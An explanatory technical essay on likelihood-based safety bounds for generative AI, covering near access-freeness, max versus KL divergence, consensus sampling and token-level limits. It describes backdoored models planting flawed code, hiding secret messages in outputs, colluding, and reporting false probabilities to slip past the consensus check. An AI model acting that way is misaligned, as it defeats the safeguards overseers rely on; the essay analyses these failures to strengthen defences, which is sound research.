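# Harm built from individually plausible tokens, and what it means for likelihood-based safety bounds

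## What a bound based on output probabilities promises

A likelihood-based safety bound is a mathematical limit on how often a generative AI system can produce harmful output. The bound compares the system that serves users with a second model, the benign model, which the operators assume rarely produces harmful output. The deployed system may be at most a fixed factor more likely than the benign model to return any given output. This limit holds even if nobody reads the output or recognises what is wrong with it. Researchers first developed such bounds to keep models from reproducing copyrighted books and images, and have since applied them to secret messages in pictures and security holes planted in AI-written code.

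A bound based on output probabilities might let harmful text through, because such text seldom consists of strange words. Instructions for making a poison use the same verbs, quantities and connecting phrases as a recipe, so a language model predicting them word by word may well give each word a high probability. Whether the instructions as a whole would pass depends on which probability the bound limits, and several quite different rules could be described as bounds based on output probabilities.

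### Probabilities of tokens and of texts

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. From the user's prompt and the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws a special end marker. The probability of a complete text follows from the ordinary rule for chains of events, which He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, take as their starting point. For a prompt x and a text y of T tokens,

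p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | y₁, x) · … · p(y_T | y₁ … y_{T−1}, x).

The product is exact even when tokens depend on each other, because each factor is a token's probability given everything before it.

Anyone with access to a model's probabilities can take a text from another source and calculate how likely the model was to write exactly that text. People cannot do this for their own work. In the 2025 talk *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, OpenAI researcher Adam Kalai points out that no human can look at a drawing of a cat and state the probability that they would have drawn exactly that cat. Two AI models can each give a probability, and if one is far higher than the other, there is reason for suspicion.

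Besides the benign model, the bounds refer to an unsafe set, U, which contains all the outputs that count as harmful for a given prompt. If the prompt asks for the code of a login page, U contains every program with a deliberate vulnerability. Nobody could list them all, but Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in a paper also called *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, stress that nobody needs to, because their guarantee holds for every possible set at once, including the right one. They want this generality because earlier work had proved that some harms, such as messages hidden in an innocent-looking image (steganography), can be infeasible to detect by inspecting the output alone, however capable the inspector.

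Here p stands for the benign model and q for the deployed system, both for one fixed prompt. The total probabilities they assign to harmful output are p(U) and q(U), respectively.

### Four rules that are easy to confuse

A phrase like "the output must be likely under the safe model" could describe more than one of the rules in this table.

| Rule | Condition | Resulting limit on q(U) |
|---|---|---|
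| Minimum token probability | p(token given the text so far) ≥ t, for each token | None, if the harmful texts pass |
| String cap | q(y) ≤ c, for each complete text y | c times the number of texts in U |
| Per-token ratio limit | q(token given the text so far) ≤ r · p(token given the text so far) | r^T · p(U), for texts of up to T tokens |
| Whole-output ratio limit | q(y) ≤ R · p(y), for each complete text y | R · p(U) |

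Under a minimum token probability, the deployed system may use only tokens to which the benign model gives at least, say, 10%. This restricts which tokens may appear but not how often the system picks them, so the worry about plausible tokens is fully justified for this rule. Suppose the benign model gives exactly 10% to each token of a harmful 20-token text. It would write that text once in 10²⁰ attempts, while the deployed system could write it every time without breaking the rule at any step.

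The string cap does not involve the benign model. It stops the system from returning one particular text over and over, but harm rarely depends on exact wording. A set of instructions with forty places where either of two synonyms would do has 2⁴⁰ versions, about 1.1 trillion. A system could choose evenly among them, giving each a probability of just under one in a trillion. It would then satisfy a cap of one in a trillion while returning the instructions to every user who asked.

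A per-token ratio limit does compare the model with the benign one, but it does so separately at each token, so the allowances multiply. With r = 1.1, which looks strict, a text of 200 tokens can be 1.1²⁰⁰ times, or roughly 190 million times, as probable as under the benign model. If the benign model's risk is one in a billion, the bound on the risk is then 19%. Designers still work token by token because the computation is feasible. As He and colleagues note, finding the best distribution over complete texts under a single overall limit would require searching every sequence the vocabulary allows, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with length. Their method also sets an allowance at each token, but it measures the allowances as average divergences rather than ratios and adds them up.

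The whole-output ratio limit applies once, to the complete text. It caps the likelihood ratio q(y)/p(y) at the same value R regardless of the text's length. Individual tokens can still differ greatly in probability from the benign model. One token can be fifty times as probable as under that model, as long as the other tokens bring the product of the per-token ratios back under R.

### The event bound

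A limit on single texts would be worth little if harm could spread itself thinly over many of them, as it can under a string cap. For the whole-output ratio limit this is impossible, and the proof takes one line. The probability that the deployed system returns something harmful is the sum of the probabilities of all the harmful texts. Put the upper limit in place of each term, then take out the common factor:

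q(U) = Σ q(y) ≤ Σ R · p(y) = R · p(U), with both sums over all y in U.

Under the event bound, if the benign model returns harmful output for some prompt once in a billion times and R = 4, the deployed system does so at most four times in a billion. This limit is the same whether U contains one harmful text or a trillion rewordings of it, because one in a billion is the benign model's total probability for everything in U.

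No rule laxer than the whole-output ratio limit would guarantee the event bound for every set. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) proves that the largest ratio over all possible sets equals the largest ratio over single outcomes. The sum above shows that no set's ratio can exceed the largest single-outcome ratio. Conversely, a set can contain just one text, so an event bound that holds for every set also limits the ratio for each whole output. A designer who wants a less demanding rule has to specify in advance which sets matter.

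They also prove that processing cannot increase the divergence. If a user translates the output, compiles it, or runs a decoder over it to extract a hidden message, the same factor R applies to the result when it is compared with the benign model's output after the same processing. Kalai and colleagues use this kind of argument for steganography. They take U to be all outputs that decode to a given secret. Their system reveals that secret with probability at most εR if the benign models would reveal it by accident with probability at most ε.

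The event bound limits the probability of U to R times p(U), and p(U) can be large. In his talk Kalai puts the chance of a successful jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training) at perhaps 5% for the models of the time, and remarks that a bound of ten times that is not much use. An enormous factor can be harmless if p(U) is small enough. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) reports an experiment on image generators in which the guaranteed factor was about 2⁵⁰¹. The paper estimates that a model with no access to a particular small picture would generate it with probability around 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰, so the product is still below 2⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰. This estimate covers only exact copies of the picture and leaves out near copies, which are more numerous. Any claim about safety therefore needs a figure, or at least an argument, for p(U) as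 well as a value for R.

### Worst case and average case

Vyas and colleagues stated the event bound as part of a criterion for copyright, near access-freeness (NAF). For each copyrighted work C, their benign model is safe_C, a model trained without C. A generative model is k-NAF if, for every prompt and every such work, its output distribution diverges from that of safe_C by at most k bits. The definition leaves open how to measure divergence, and Vyas and colleagues offer two main choices.

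Max divergence is the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio over all outputs. With base-2 logarithms, a max divergence of at most k bits is the same as the whole-output ratio limit with R = 2ᵏ, so 2 bits correspond to a factor of 4. Summing this limit over the outputs in the unsafe set gives the event bound, which is Lemma 2.2 of the paper.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log-likelihood ratio over the deployed system's outputs. Van Erven and Harremoës show that it is never larger than max divergence. It can be much smaller, which is a problem because the average can be low even when a rare output has an enormous likelihood ratio.

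Suppose the deployed system behaves exactly like the benign model 99% of the time, and in the remaining 1% returns one fixed harmful text, to which the benign model gives a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The KL divergence is about 0.92 bits. Someone who treated this as a limit on the probability ratio would conclude that the harmful text was at most 1.9 times as likely as under the benign model, and so still extremely rare. In fact it appears in about one of every hundred outputs. The max divergence is about 93 bits because it depends on the largest probability ratio, which here is the ratio for the harmful text.

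To get an event bound from KL divergence, Vyas and colleagues need an extra assumption, which they state in Lemma 2.3: the logarithm of the ratio must stay close to its average. More precisely, with probability at least 1 − δ it must lie within a fraction ε of the average. Then

q(U) ≤ 2^((1+ε)k) · p(U) + δ.

For outputs whose ratio is near the average, the sum works as before with a slightly larger factor. The other outputs have a total probability of at most δ, and the bound counts all of them as harmful. In the invented case, δ has to be about 0.01 (unless ε is so large that the factor becomes useless), and the lemma then gives a limit of about one in a hundred. This limit is correct, but it comes entirely from δ rather than from the small divergence.

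*What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (Vijayavallabh, 2026) calculates how much is lost without the assumption, using surprisal, the negative logarithm of an event's probability under the benign model. Let S be the surprisal and K the permitted divergence, both in natural-logarithm units (nats). Limiting max divergence keeps the event's probability below e^(K−S), but limiting KL divergence keeps it below only about K/S. The study's typical protected passage was 64 tokens long and had a surprisal of 204.8 nats. With a budget of half that amount, a limit on max divergence would hold the chance of reproducing the passage to about 3 in 10⁴⁵, while a limit on KL divergence would allow it to appear about half the time. The two limits agree again only once K reaches S, when neither rules anything out.

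KL divergence is still easier to budget as a text grows, because the divergence of the whole text is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. He and colleagues work mainly with it for this reason, although they show that their guarantee also carries over to max divergence. But readers need to know which measure a publisher used, since a budget of "2 bits" limits any increase in an output's probability to a factor of four under max divergence and sets no fixed limit on that factor under KL divergence.

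### Plausible tokens do not make a probable text

A benign model can give every token of a harmful text a high probability and still be almost certain never to produce the whole text. Suppose the harmful text made of ordinary words is 1,000 tokens long and the benign model gives each token a probability of 0.9, which is generous for real prose. The probability of the whole text is then 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁶. Even at 0.99 per token, the model would write it only about once in 23,000 attempts.

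Low joint probability does not identify harmful texts, because long harmless texts have it too. Joint probability mostly reflects how long a text is and how much freedom its author had in wording it. Vijayavallabh reports a surprisal of 204.8 nats for 64 tokens of published writing, which corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁹, or about 4% per token. Any letter, essay or proof of reasonable length is so improbable that it would never recur by chance. A filter that rejected everything below some minimum joint probability would therefore reject nearly all long texts, and it would let through short harmful ones, such as the word "yes" in answer to a question where that answer does harm.

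Dividing one model's probability by the other's removes most of this effect. If both models give a harmless essay a probability of 10⁻⁴⁶, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the essay passes under any R of 1 or more. Suppose instead that an attacker has altered the deployed system so that it always answers a certain request with the same 1,000-token program, which contains a concealed flaw. The benign model again gives each token a probability of 0.9, but the deployed system gives the whole program a probability of 1. The ratio is therefore about 6 × 10⁴⁵, far beyond any R that an operator would choose, even though each token is likely under the benign model.

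Kalai and colleagues illustrate the same thing with three generated pictures of a horse running through a meadow, the third of which encodes a fictitious credit card number. All three look equally innocent, but the probabilities distinguish the third, because the model that generated it assigns it a much higher probability than either of the other two models does.

The event bound depends on p(U), the benign probability of all harmful texts together. This can't be inferred from the probability of any single text, because many very unlikely texts can add up to a much larger total. If a dangerous piece of advice has 10⁴⁰ possible wordings, each with a benign probability of 10⁻⁴⁶, the benign model gives the advice once in a million times.

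### From copyright to AI safety

The idea predates its use on language models. In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, proposed the quantilizer, an agent meant to be less dangerous than one that always takes the highest-scoring action. It starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a human might take, and picks at random from the top 10% by score. No action can then be more than ten times as probable as it was in the base distribution. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), reports that the expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of the base distribution, and that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

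In their 2023 paper on copyright, Vyas and colleagues added a way to build a system that meets such a limit when no clean benign model is available. They split the training data in two, so that each protected work falls in only one half, and train a model on each half. For every possible output, they take the smaller of the two models' probabilities, then rescale the results to sum to 1. For any protected work, at least one of the two models was trained without it, and the combined model has to stay close to that one. In the paper's example, each model has memorised a different work and returns it half the time, but the two models otherwise behave identically. The combined model returns neither work, and every other output is twice as probable as under either original, a divergence of 1 bit.

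Others have used the criterion for different purposes, including access control, privacy and resistance to poisoned training data, according to *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026), which also cautions that the bounds can be too large to mean much in practice. In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Cohen (2025) proves that NAF models can still enable verbatim copying, for example through a series of prompts.

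Kalai and colleagues brought the idea to AI safety in 2025. Unlike in the copyright case, where one model has merely been trained on the protected book, some of the models may be malicious, and nobody knows which. Their algorithm, consensus sampling, draws candidate outputs from several models and keeps one only to the extent that enough of the models give it a comparable probability. If it keeps none, it abstains and returns nothing. The risk is at most R times the average risk of the safest few models, which serve as the benign model even though nobody has identified them. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), proposes a version that never abstains.

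The move to safety also changed the grounds for believing that p(U) is small. For copyright, the length of the passage is a decent reason to believe it. A model without access to a novel would reproduce a long stretch of it only by what Vyas and colleagues call a "monkeys on typewriter" accident, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially with length. (This argument fails if the user pastes the passage into the prompt and asks for it back.) Harmful advice doesn't have to match an original word for word, so a benign model is unlikely to give it only if training made it unlikely. That is a reasonable assumption for secret messages and deliberately planted vulnerabilities, which an honest model has no reason to produce, but a much less reasonable one for the kinds of request on which current models are known to fail.

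For one prompt and one output, the event bound holds whenever the ratio limit holds for the whole output, however ordinary the words. But in a real system, harm made of ordinary pieces may escape the bound if the operators enforced a different rule, compared the system with a model that is not benign enough, or separately counted outputs that a user will combine.

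## Consensus sampling: when ordinary-looking tokens do not break the bound

The whole-output ratio limit requires a benign model for comparison, but an operator may have several models without knowing which are benign. Any of them might have a backdoor, a trigger phrase that makes the model misbehave and that ordinary testing is unlikely to find. Consensus sampling scores every draft under all of the models, so the operator doesn't need to know which ones are benign.

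### The algorithm

The algorithm that Kalai and colleagues propose combines k models. For a given prompt, model i gives each complete output y a probability pᵢ(y). The operator chooses two whole numbers: s, the number of models assumed to be safe, and R, the maximum number of attempts. Each attempt has these steps:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and let it write a complete output y. This amounts to drawing y from the equal mixture of all k distributions.
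2. Compute the probability of y under each of the k models and sort the results from smallest to largest, p₍₁₎(y) ≤ p₍₂₎(y) ≤ … ≤ p₍ₖ₎(y).
3. Return y with probability equal to the average of the s smallest values divided by the average of all k values.
4. Otherwise discard y and try again. After R failed attempts, abstain.

Suppose an operator combines three models and sets s = 2. The models might assign a harmless email reply probabilities of 4, 5 and 9 in a trillion. The two smallest average 4.5 and all three average 6, so if the algorithm draws this reply, it returns it with probability 4.5/6, or 75%.

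Suppose one of the three models is the altered model from the earlier example, which always returns the same flawed program. The two honest models assign a high probability to each of its tokens but a probability of only about 10⁻⁴⁶ to the whole program. The algorithm picks the altered model, and therefore draws the program, in one attempt in three. The program's average probability across all three models is about ⅓, so once it is drawn, the algorithm returns it with probability about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁶. The plausibility of individual tokens affects this result only through the honest models' probability for the whole program.

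The algorithm uses the smallest values because an average would let one bad model through. Returning every draw from the mixture would deliver the flawed program a third of the time. More elaborate averaging has the same weakness. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) analyse a common safeguard that penalises a new model for its KL divergence from each of two reference models. They prove that the penalty alone leads to either the arithmetic mean of the two references or their rescaled geometric mean, depending on the direction of the divergence. If one reference makes a token nine times as probable as the original model did, and the other leaves it alone, the arithmetic mean still makes it five times as probable and the geometric mean at least three times, while the smaller of the two probabilities is the original one.

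Setting s lower makes the algorithm more cautious, because fewer models then have to be safe for the bound to be useful. With s = k, the two averages are equal, so the algorithm accepts every draft and provides no protection. The algorithm needs only modest computation, because each attempt takes one generation and k scorings, and scoring an existing text is much faster than generating one.

### Why the risk is at most R times that of the safest models

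Write f(y) for the average of all k probabilities and g(y) for the average of the s smallest. An attempt draws y with probability f(y) and then accepts it with probability g(y)/f(y). It therefore returns y with probability

f(y) · g(y)/f(y) = g(y).

The mixture cancels out, and with it the enormous probability that an altered model gives to its own text. Let Z be the sum of g(y) over all outputs, which is the probability that a single attempt returns anything at all. The algorithm reaches its second attempt with probability 1 − Z, its third with probability (1 − Z)², and so on. Adding up the attempts gives the probability of y under the whole algorithm:

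q(y) = g(y) · [1 + (1 − Z) + … + (1 − Z)^(R−1)] ≤ R · g(y).

The next step compares g with the safe models. Take any group S of s models. Their average probability for y cannot be below g(y), since no s of the k values have a smaller average than the s smallest. Summing over the unsafe set U then gives

q(U) ≤ R · Σ g(y) ≤ R · (average of pᵢ(U) over the models in S).

This holds for every group of s models, including the s models with the lowest total risk, which completes the proof.

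It matters that the proof fixes the group before summing over outputs. The first published version worked rank by rank instead. It relied on the false claim that the i-th smallest probability of each harmful output, summed over those outputs, is at most the i-th smallest of the models' overall risks. Suppose there are two models and two harmful outputs. One model returns the first harmful output 10% of the time and never the second, while the other returns the second 10% of the time and never the first. The second-smallest probability is 10% for each output, which adds up to 20%, but the second-smallest overall risk is 10%. The theorem still holds, because it needs the inequality only for the sum of the s smallest values, where it is true. The later version of the paper uses a fixed group, as above.

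Nobody has to know which models are in the safe group, and the group can differ from prompt to prompt. An attacker who wants a backdoor to work must therefore plant it in more than k − s of the models, and the same prompt must trigger harmful outputs that those models share. With three models and s = 2, the attacker must compromise at least two. But some jailbreaks work on many companies' models at once, and then even the s safest models are unsafe.

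With two models and s = 1, the risk is at most R times that of the better model, so only one of the two needs to be good. Kalai and colleagues present the guarantee in this form to a general audience.

### How often the algorithm abstains

A single attempt fails with probability 1 − Z, so the abstention rate is exactly (1 − Z)^R. Unsafe models also influence Z. A malicious model can give probability zero to everything an honest model would generate, which lowers the average of the smallest values and makes the algorithm reject good drafts. This does not produce harmful output, but it could make the system useless.

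This sabotage is limited if more than half of the models are safe. With three models and s = 2, let m(y) be the smaller of the two probabilities that the honest models give to y. Whatever the third model does, the second-smallest of the three values is at least m(y), so the average of the two smallest is at least m(y)/2. The sum of m(y) over all outputs is the probability mass the honest models share, called their overlap, so Z is at least half the overlap. If the overlap is 0.2, each attempt succeeds with probability at least 0.1, and the algorithm abstains with probability at most 0.9^R.

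The general theorem replaces the pair of honest models with a larger group. Let a = k − s be the number of models that may be unsafe, and let Δ be the largest overlap among any a + 1 of the safe ones. If s > k/2, then

abstention rate ≤ (1 − Δ/s)^R.

For any given output, at most a models can rank above the s smallest, so any a + 1 safe models include at least one of the s smallest. The proof uses the majority only in this step, and the risk bound doesn't need a majority.

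The risk bound grows in proportion to the number of attempts, R, while the bound on abstention shrinks exponentially. With an overlap of 0.2, ten attempts limit abstention to at most 35%. Getting that limit below 1% takes 44 attempts, which raises the risk bound to 44 times the honest models' risk. An operator willing to accept a larger factor can also multiply the acceptance probability by 2ᴸ, capped at 1. This raises the risk bound to 2ᴸ · R times the honest models' risk, but is faster than running 2ᴸ times as many attempts.

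An overlap of 0.2 may be unachievable for long texts. Suppose two honest models are identical except that, wherever a sentence would allow either a comma or a dash, one uses the comma half the time and the other 60% of the time. After 1,000 independent choices, their overlap is about 0.14%. A hostile third model could then keep Z as low as 0.07%, and the algorithm would still abstain 93% of the time after 100 attempts, even though the honest models differ only in punctuation. Real models should overlap somewhat more than this, because a capable model that has used commas for half a page tends to keep using them, whichever mark it would otherwise use more often. But the overlap can still shrink exponentially with length, and it may be tiny for language models that weren't designed to overlap.

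Narang and colleagues built a test case that makes this problem easy to see. They fine-tuned two models to end every response with a joke, which was the behaviour they wanted. They also trained in an unwanted behaviour: one model began its responses with "Eagle:" and the other with "Topaz:", almost every time. They compared several methods, including consensus sampling on whole outputs with 64 requests. If each model uses its own prefix in 99% of responses, the overlap is at most 2%, so with R = 10 the algorithm would have to abstain at least 82% of the time. The models agree on nearly everything the user cares about, but the algorithm compares complete responses, so two that differ only in the first word count as different. Narang and colleagues' own method compares the models at each token, so it can drop the prefix and keep the joke, but it gives up the single limit on the complete output.

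### What happens without abstention

An algorithm that declines to answer most questions is a poor product, and there is an obvious alternative. Instead of abstaining when the models agree on little, a system could rescale whatever agreement there is until the probabilities sum to 1. The two-model rule of Vyas and colleagues, called CP for copy protection, does exactly this:

p(y) = min{q₁(y), q₂(y)} / Z, where Z = Σ min{q₁(y), q₂(y)}.

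Suppose the first model has memorised a text and returns it with probability 1, while the second has never seen the text and gives it probability 10⁻⁴⁰. The rule takes the smaller of the two probabilities for each output and divides it by the total. The smaller probability is 10⁻⁴⁰ for the memorised text and zero for every other output, because the first model never returns those. The total is therefore also 10⁻⁴⁰, so the rule returns the memorised text with probability 1, although the second model was almost certain not to write it.

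Cohen proves that this can happen for every work in a training set whose ideas differ from those of the other works there, and credits the observation to Thomas Steinke. The proof uses a deliberately bad training method, which trains an ordinary model and also builds an index that maps each work's ideas, which copyright doesn't protect, to the work itself. If a prompt matches an entry, the trained model returns that work; otherwise the ordinary model answers. The CP rule splits the training data, so only one of its two models has the work in its index. The other uses its ordinary model, which gives every possible text at least a tiny probability. The work is then the only text with nonzero probability under both models, so rescaling raises its probability to 1. A request for advice in rhyme about making one's way in life could therefore produce the full text of *Oh, the Places You'll Go!*,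 even though the prompt contains none of its wording.

This is consistent with the theorem of Vyas and colleagues, which limits the divergence from the safe model to log(1/Z) bits, where Z depends on the prompt. Here log(1/Z) is about 133 bits, which allows an output to be about 10⁴⁰ times as likely as under the safe model. The safe model gives copying a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, so the upper limit on the probability of copying is 1, and the bound excludes nothing. As Cohen notes, the rule has no fixed k that covers all prompts. A user who sees only the output would have no warning that the guarantee gives no protection for this prompt.

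Vyas and colleagues also offer a variant, CP-k, which keeps drawing from a model until it gets an output whose likelihood ratio is at most 2ᵏ. In Cohen's construction, this variant can run forever because the model keeps producing the same memorised text and the algorithm keeps rejecting it. Cohen also discusses some evidence of trouble outside such constructions, from an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on image generators with this kind of protection. When they used a picture's caption from the training data, a single request produced an infringing image 0.40% of the time. Prompts written with access to the model's internals raised this to 8.52%. Cohen suspects the same mechanism, a memorised picture so probable that it survives the reweighting. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the attackers drew many images and kept a fixed percentage with the lowest ratios, instead of fixing k as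 the original algorithm does. Some of the images they kept may therefore have had very high ratios.

With the same two models and s = 1, half of consensus sampling's attempts draw the memorised text, and each of those accepts it with probability 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰. Even with R = 100, the algorithm returns the text with probability at most 10⁻³⁸, and otherwise it abstains. If R had no limit, consensus sampling with two models would produce exactly the CP distribution, because an attempt that returns something returns y with probability g(y)/Z, where g(y) is the smaller of the two models' probabilities for y. Limiting the number of attempts keeps the factor at R when Z is tiny.

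No system that always answers can have a worst-case factor below 1/Z, which was 10⁴⁰ in the case of the memorised text. The rescaled distribution g(y)/Z achieves this minimum. Any other system that always answers also has probabilities that sum to 1, so it must give at least one output y a probability above g(y)/Z. The s models that give y the least probability assign it g(y) on average, so the system exceeds their average by a factor of more than 1/Z. If those are the safe models, the system's guarantee is worse than that of the rescaled distribution.

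*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* nevertheless removes abstention. Its algorithm runs R attempts in the same way, but keeps the rejected drafts and their acceptance probabilities. If every attempt fails, it takes the few drafts that came closest to acceptance and returns the one the models give the most probability, ignoring the s smallest model probabilities for each draft. The paper tested both algorithms in 8,000 simulated runs per setting. It built the safe models from the output distributions of three Qwen models on prompts from two collections of harmful requests, and the unsafe models by perturbing those distributions. It reports a "safe rate" of 83% for the new algorithm and 20% for consensus sampling.

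That comparison counts every abstention as a safety failure. The result changes when abstentions are counted separately from answers that came from unsafe models.

| Setting and algorithm | Answer from a safe model | Answer from an unsafe model | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe minority, consensus sampling | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| Unsafe minority, version without abstention | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Colluding models, consensus sampling | 1% | 16% | 83% |
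| Colluding models, version without abstention | 68% | 32% | 0% |

The version without abstention is much more useful, but it returned about twice as many answers from unsafe models in both settings. An answer from an unsafe model isn't necessarily harmful, since consensus sampling accepts an answer only to the extent that other models might have written it. The simulations recorded which model each answer came from, not whether the answer was harmful, so we can learn little from them about risk as the theorem defines it. They do show that abstention can make consensus sampling much less useful, since with colluding models it returned no answer in five cases out of six.

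The risk bound for the new algorithm has an extra term, (1 − Z)^R times the probability that the final choice among rejected drafts is harmful. The paper treats this term as negligible for large R, which is right only if Z is not close to zero. Suppose the only text that two honest models can both produce is a planted one, to which each assigns probability 10⁻⁴⁰, and a third model always returns that text. With ten attempts, consensus sampling would almost certainly abstain. The version without abstention would return the planted text about 98% of the time, the chance that at least one of the ten drafts came from the third model. The planted text has the highest acceptance probability among the rejected drafts (all the others have zero) and the strongest support from the one model left out of the average.

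### Hidden messages as a test

Secret messages are a severe test case for the worry about harm built from plausible tokens. A good hiding scheme can produce outputs that, across all the messages a sender might choose, follow exactly the same distribution as honest ones, so no one can tell by inspection which outputs carry a message.

Hidden content can still be detected from the probabilities under each model, provided they are the probabilities for the message actually sent. Suppose a model hides one particular 67-bit number in its outputs so that the right decoder always recovers it. The same decoder would get effectively random numbers from an honest model's outputs, and would get this one with probability 2⁻⁶⁷, or about 7 × 10⁻²¹. The altered model must therefore put all of its probability on a set of outputs whose total probability under the honest model is 2⁻⁶⁷. Some of these outputs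 must be at least 2⁶⁷ times as probable under the altered model, however the number is hidden and however natural the outputs look. With R = 4, the event bound limits the chance of delivering the number to about 3 × 10⁻²⁰.

A small experiment tested this with image generators on 30 prompts. The unsafe source hid a 67-bit number in its pictures, and with no safeguard in place, the decoder recovered the number from all 150 altered images. Consensus sampling returned no unsafe image in 30 trials at any value of R. It abstained in 37% of trials at R = 1 and in none at R = 4.

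With 30 trials, the exact 95% confidence interval for the abstention rate at R = 1 is wide, from about 20% to 56%. The zero counts for unsafe outputs and for abstention at R = 4 are each compatible with a true rate of up to about 12%. The drop in abstention is about what the formula predicts. If every prompt had the same Z, a failure rate of 37% for one attempt would become 2% for four, and the expected number of abstentions in 30 trials would be less than one.

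The researchers call the experiment a sanity check, and it couldn't be much more than that. A sample that can rule out only risks above 12% is no test of a limit of 3 × 10⁻²⁰. Confidence in that limit has to come from the proof and from the assumption about honest models. What the trials can show is that the software does what the theorem describes and that these particular generators overlap enough to be usable. Overlap can't be taken for granted: the image generators of Vyas and colleagues, with their factor of about 2⁵⁰¹, agreed so little that consensus sampling would abstain practically always. (A separate experiment on synthetic bit strings concerns what leaks over many queries.)

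Training data can also carry hidden influence. Narang and colleagues fine-tuned models on number sequences written by a model with a secret preference for pandas or for eagles, after removing every sequence that mentioned the animal. Training on such data can pass on the preference even though nothing in the numbers shows it. Comparing models trained on different sources suppressed the preference but kept the joke-telling that both sources taught. The researchers applied their agreement rule token by token, so the result supports comparing sources in general, but not the bound on complete outputs.

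All of this requires every model, including the malicious ones, to report truthful probabilities. Suppose the altered model always returns its flawed program but reports a probability of 10⁻⁴⁶ for it, the same as the honest models. The average of the two smallest values then equals the average of all three, so the algorithm accepts the program whenever it draws it, which happens in a third of first attempts. An operator who has the model's weights can prevent this by computing the probabilities and drawing the tokens with software they control. An operator who gets both the text and the number from another company's server has to trust the number. Models that reason at length before they answer are harder to handle, because the probability of the answer alone is a sum over every line of reasoning that could have led to it. The operator can avoid that sum by treating the reasoning as part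 of the output, but then the models have to overlap on the reasoning too.

When the probabilities are truthful, the unsafe models have very little influence. For any group of s models, consensus sampling has exactly the same output distribution as a procedure in which the group writes R independent drafts, each by a randomly chosen member, and an adversary who controls the remaining models either chooses one draft or discards them all. With R = 4, the adversary has five options, which also limits how much information one answer can leak. If the group is honest, a harmful text can reach the user only if it is one of the group's drafts, and R drafts are at most R times as likely to contain a harmful text as a single draft. The limit still applies when the harm is built from plausible tokens, because an honest model would have to write the whole text.

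## Limits set token by token and how they add up over a long text

Consensus sampling accepts or rejects complete drafts, and on long texts it may reject all of them. Many methods for language models instead apply their limit at each token, so they can always continue the text.

The main obstacle to a limit on complete texts is computation. The two-model rule of Vyas and colleagues divides the smaller of the two models' probabilities by their overlap. For complete texts, the overlap is a sum with one term for every text the models could write. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ texts of 20 tokens. For a single token, the sum has only 32,000 terms, and the models compute all those probabilities anyway.

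Consensus sampling draws complete drafts, so it has no per-token limits to add up. However, the user has to wait for a whole draft, while a token-level system can show each word as it writes it.

### How the allowances multiply

Let Z₁ be the overlap of the two models at the first token, Z₂ their overlap at the second, and so on. Because the rule divides by the overlap, no token can be more than 1/Z times as probable as under either model. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so these factors multiply:

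q(y)/p(y) ≤ (1/Z₁) · (1/Z₂) · … · (1/Z_T).

Even an overlap of 0.95 at every token allows a factor of (1/0.95)⁵⁰⁰ over 500 tokens, which is about 137 billion, or 37 bits. If the benign model produces some kind of harmful output with a probability above 2⁻³⁷, the event bound is above 1, so it rules nothing out.

For most texts the true ratio is much smaller than this limit. When the benign model gives a token more probability than the unsafe model does, the ratio for that token is below 1/Z and may even be below 1. But the limit is exact for texts that the unsafe model favours at every token, which are the texts that most need to be restrained. The benign model gives each token in such a text the smaller probability, and the rule divides that probability by Z, so the text's ratio equals the full product.

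A rule applied token by token can also allow a far larger factor than the same rule applied to complete texts. In the example of two models that differ only in punctuation, one uses a comma half the time and the other 60% of the time. Their overlap at each choice is 0.9, so 1,000 choices allow a factor of (1/0.9)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 152 bits. Their overlap on complete texts was about 0.14%, so applying the rule once to the whole text allows a factor of about 700, or 9.5 bits. The token-level rule allows a new factor at each choice, and a text consisting only of commas can reach the maximum every time.

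Starting afresh at each token does more damage when one model has memorised a text. Suppose the unsafe model returns one 100-token text half the time and otherwise behaves like the benign model, which gives each token of that text a probability of 10%. The two-model rule returns the memorised text with probability 2 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ when applied to complete texts, but about 9% of the time when applied token by token.

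The first token of the memorised text gets a probability of only 18%. But if a reply does start with that token, the odds are ten to one that the unsafe model is reciting, so that model gives the next memorised token a probability of 92% and leaves very little for any alternative. The rule takes the smaller of the models' probabilities for each token, which is 10% for the memorised token and almost zero for the others. After rescaling, the memorised token has a probability of 55% at the second position, 92% at the third and 99% at the fourth. The system then almost always recites the rest, and a longer text would be no better protected.

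### What early experiments measured

In 2023, Vyas and colleagues tested their rule on language models, applying it token by token. They trained small GPT-style models of two sizes on each of two disjoint parts of C4, a large collection of web text, then combined the two models of each size. The combined models predicted text slightly better than the originals. At 350 million parameters, the loss (the average surprisal of the next token in real text) fell from 3.2 to 3.16 with the original rule, which uses the minimum of the two models' probabilities, and to 3.13 with a variant that uses their geometric mean.

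They also averaged the logarithm of 1/Z over many passages. The table adds the overlap and the 500-token total that these averages imply.

| Size of each model | Average log(1/Z) per token | Average entropy per token | Implied overlap | Implied total for 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | 0.508 | 3.637 | 70% | 254 bits |
| 350 million parameters | 0.228 | 3.225 | 85% | 114 bits |

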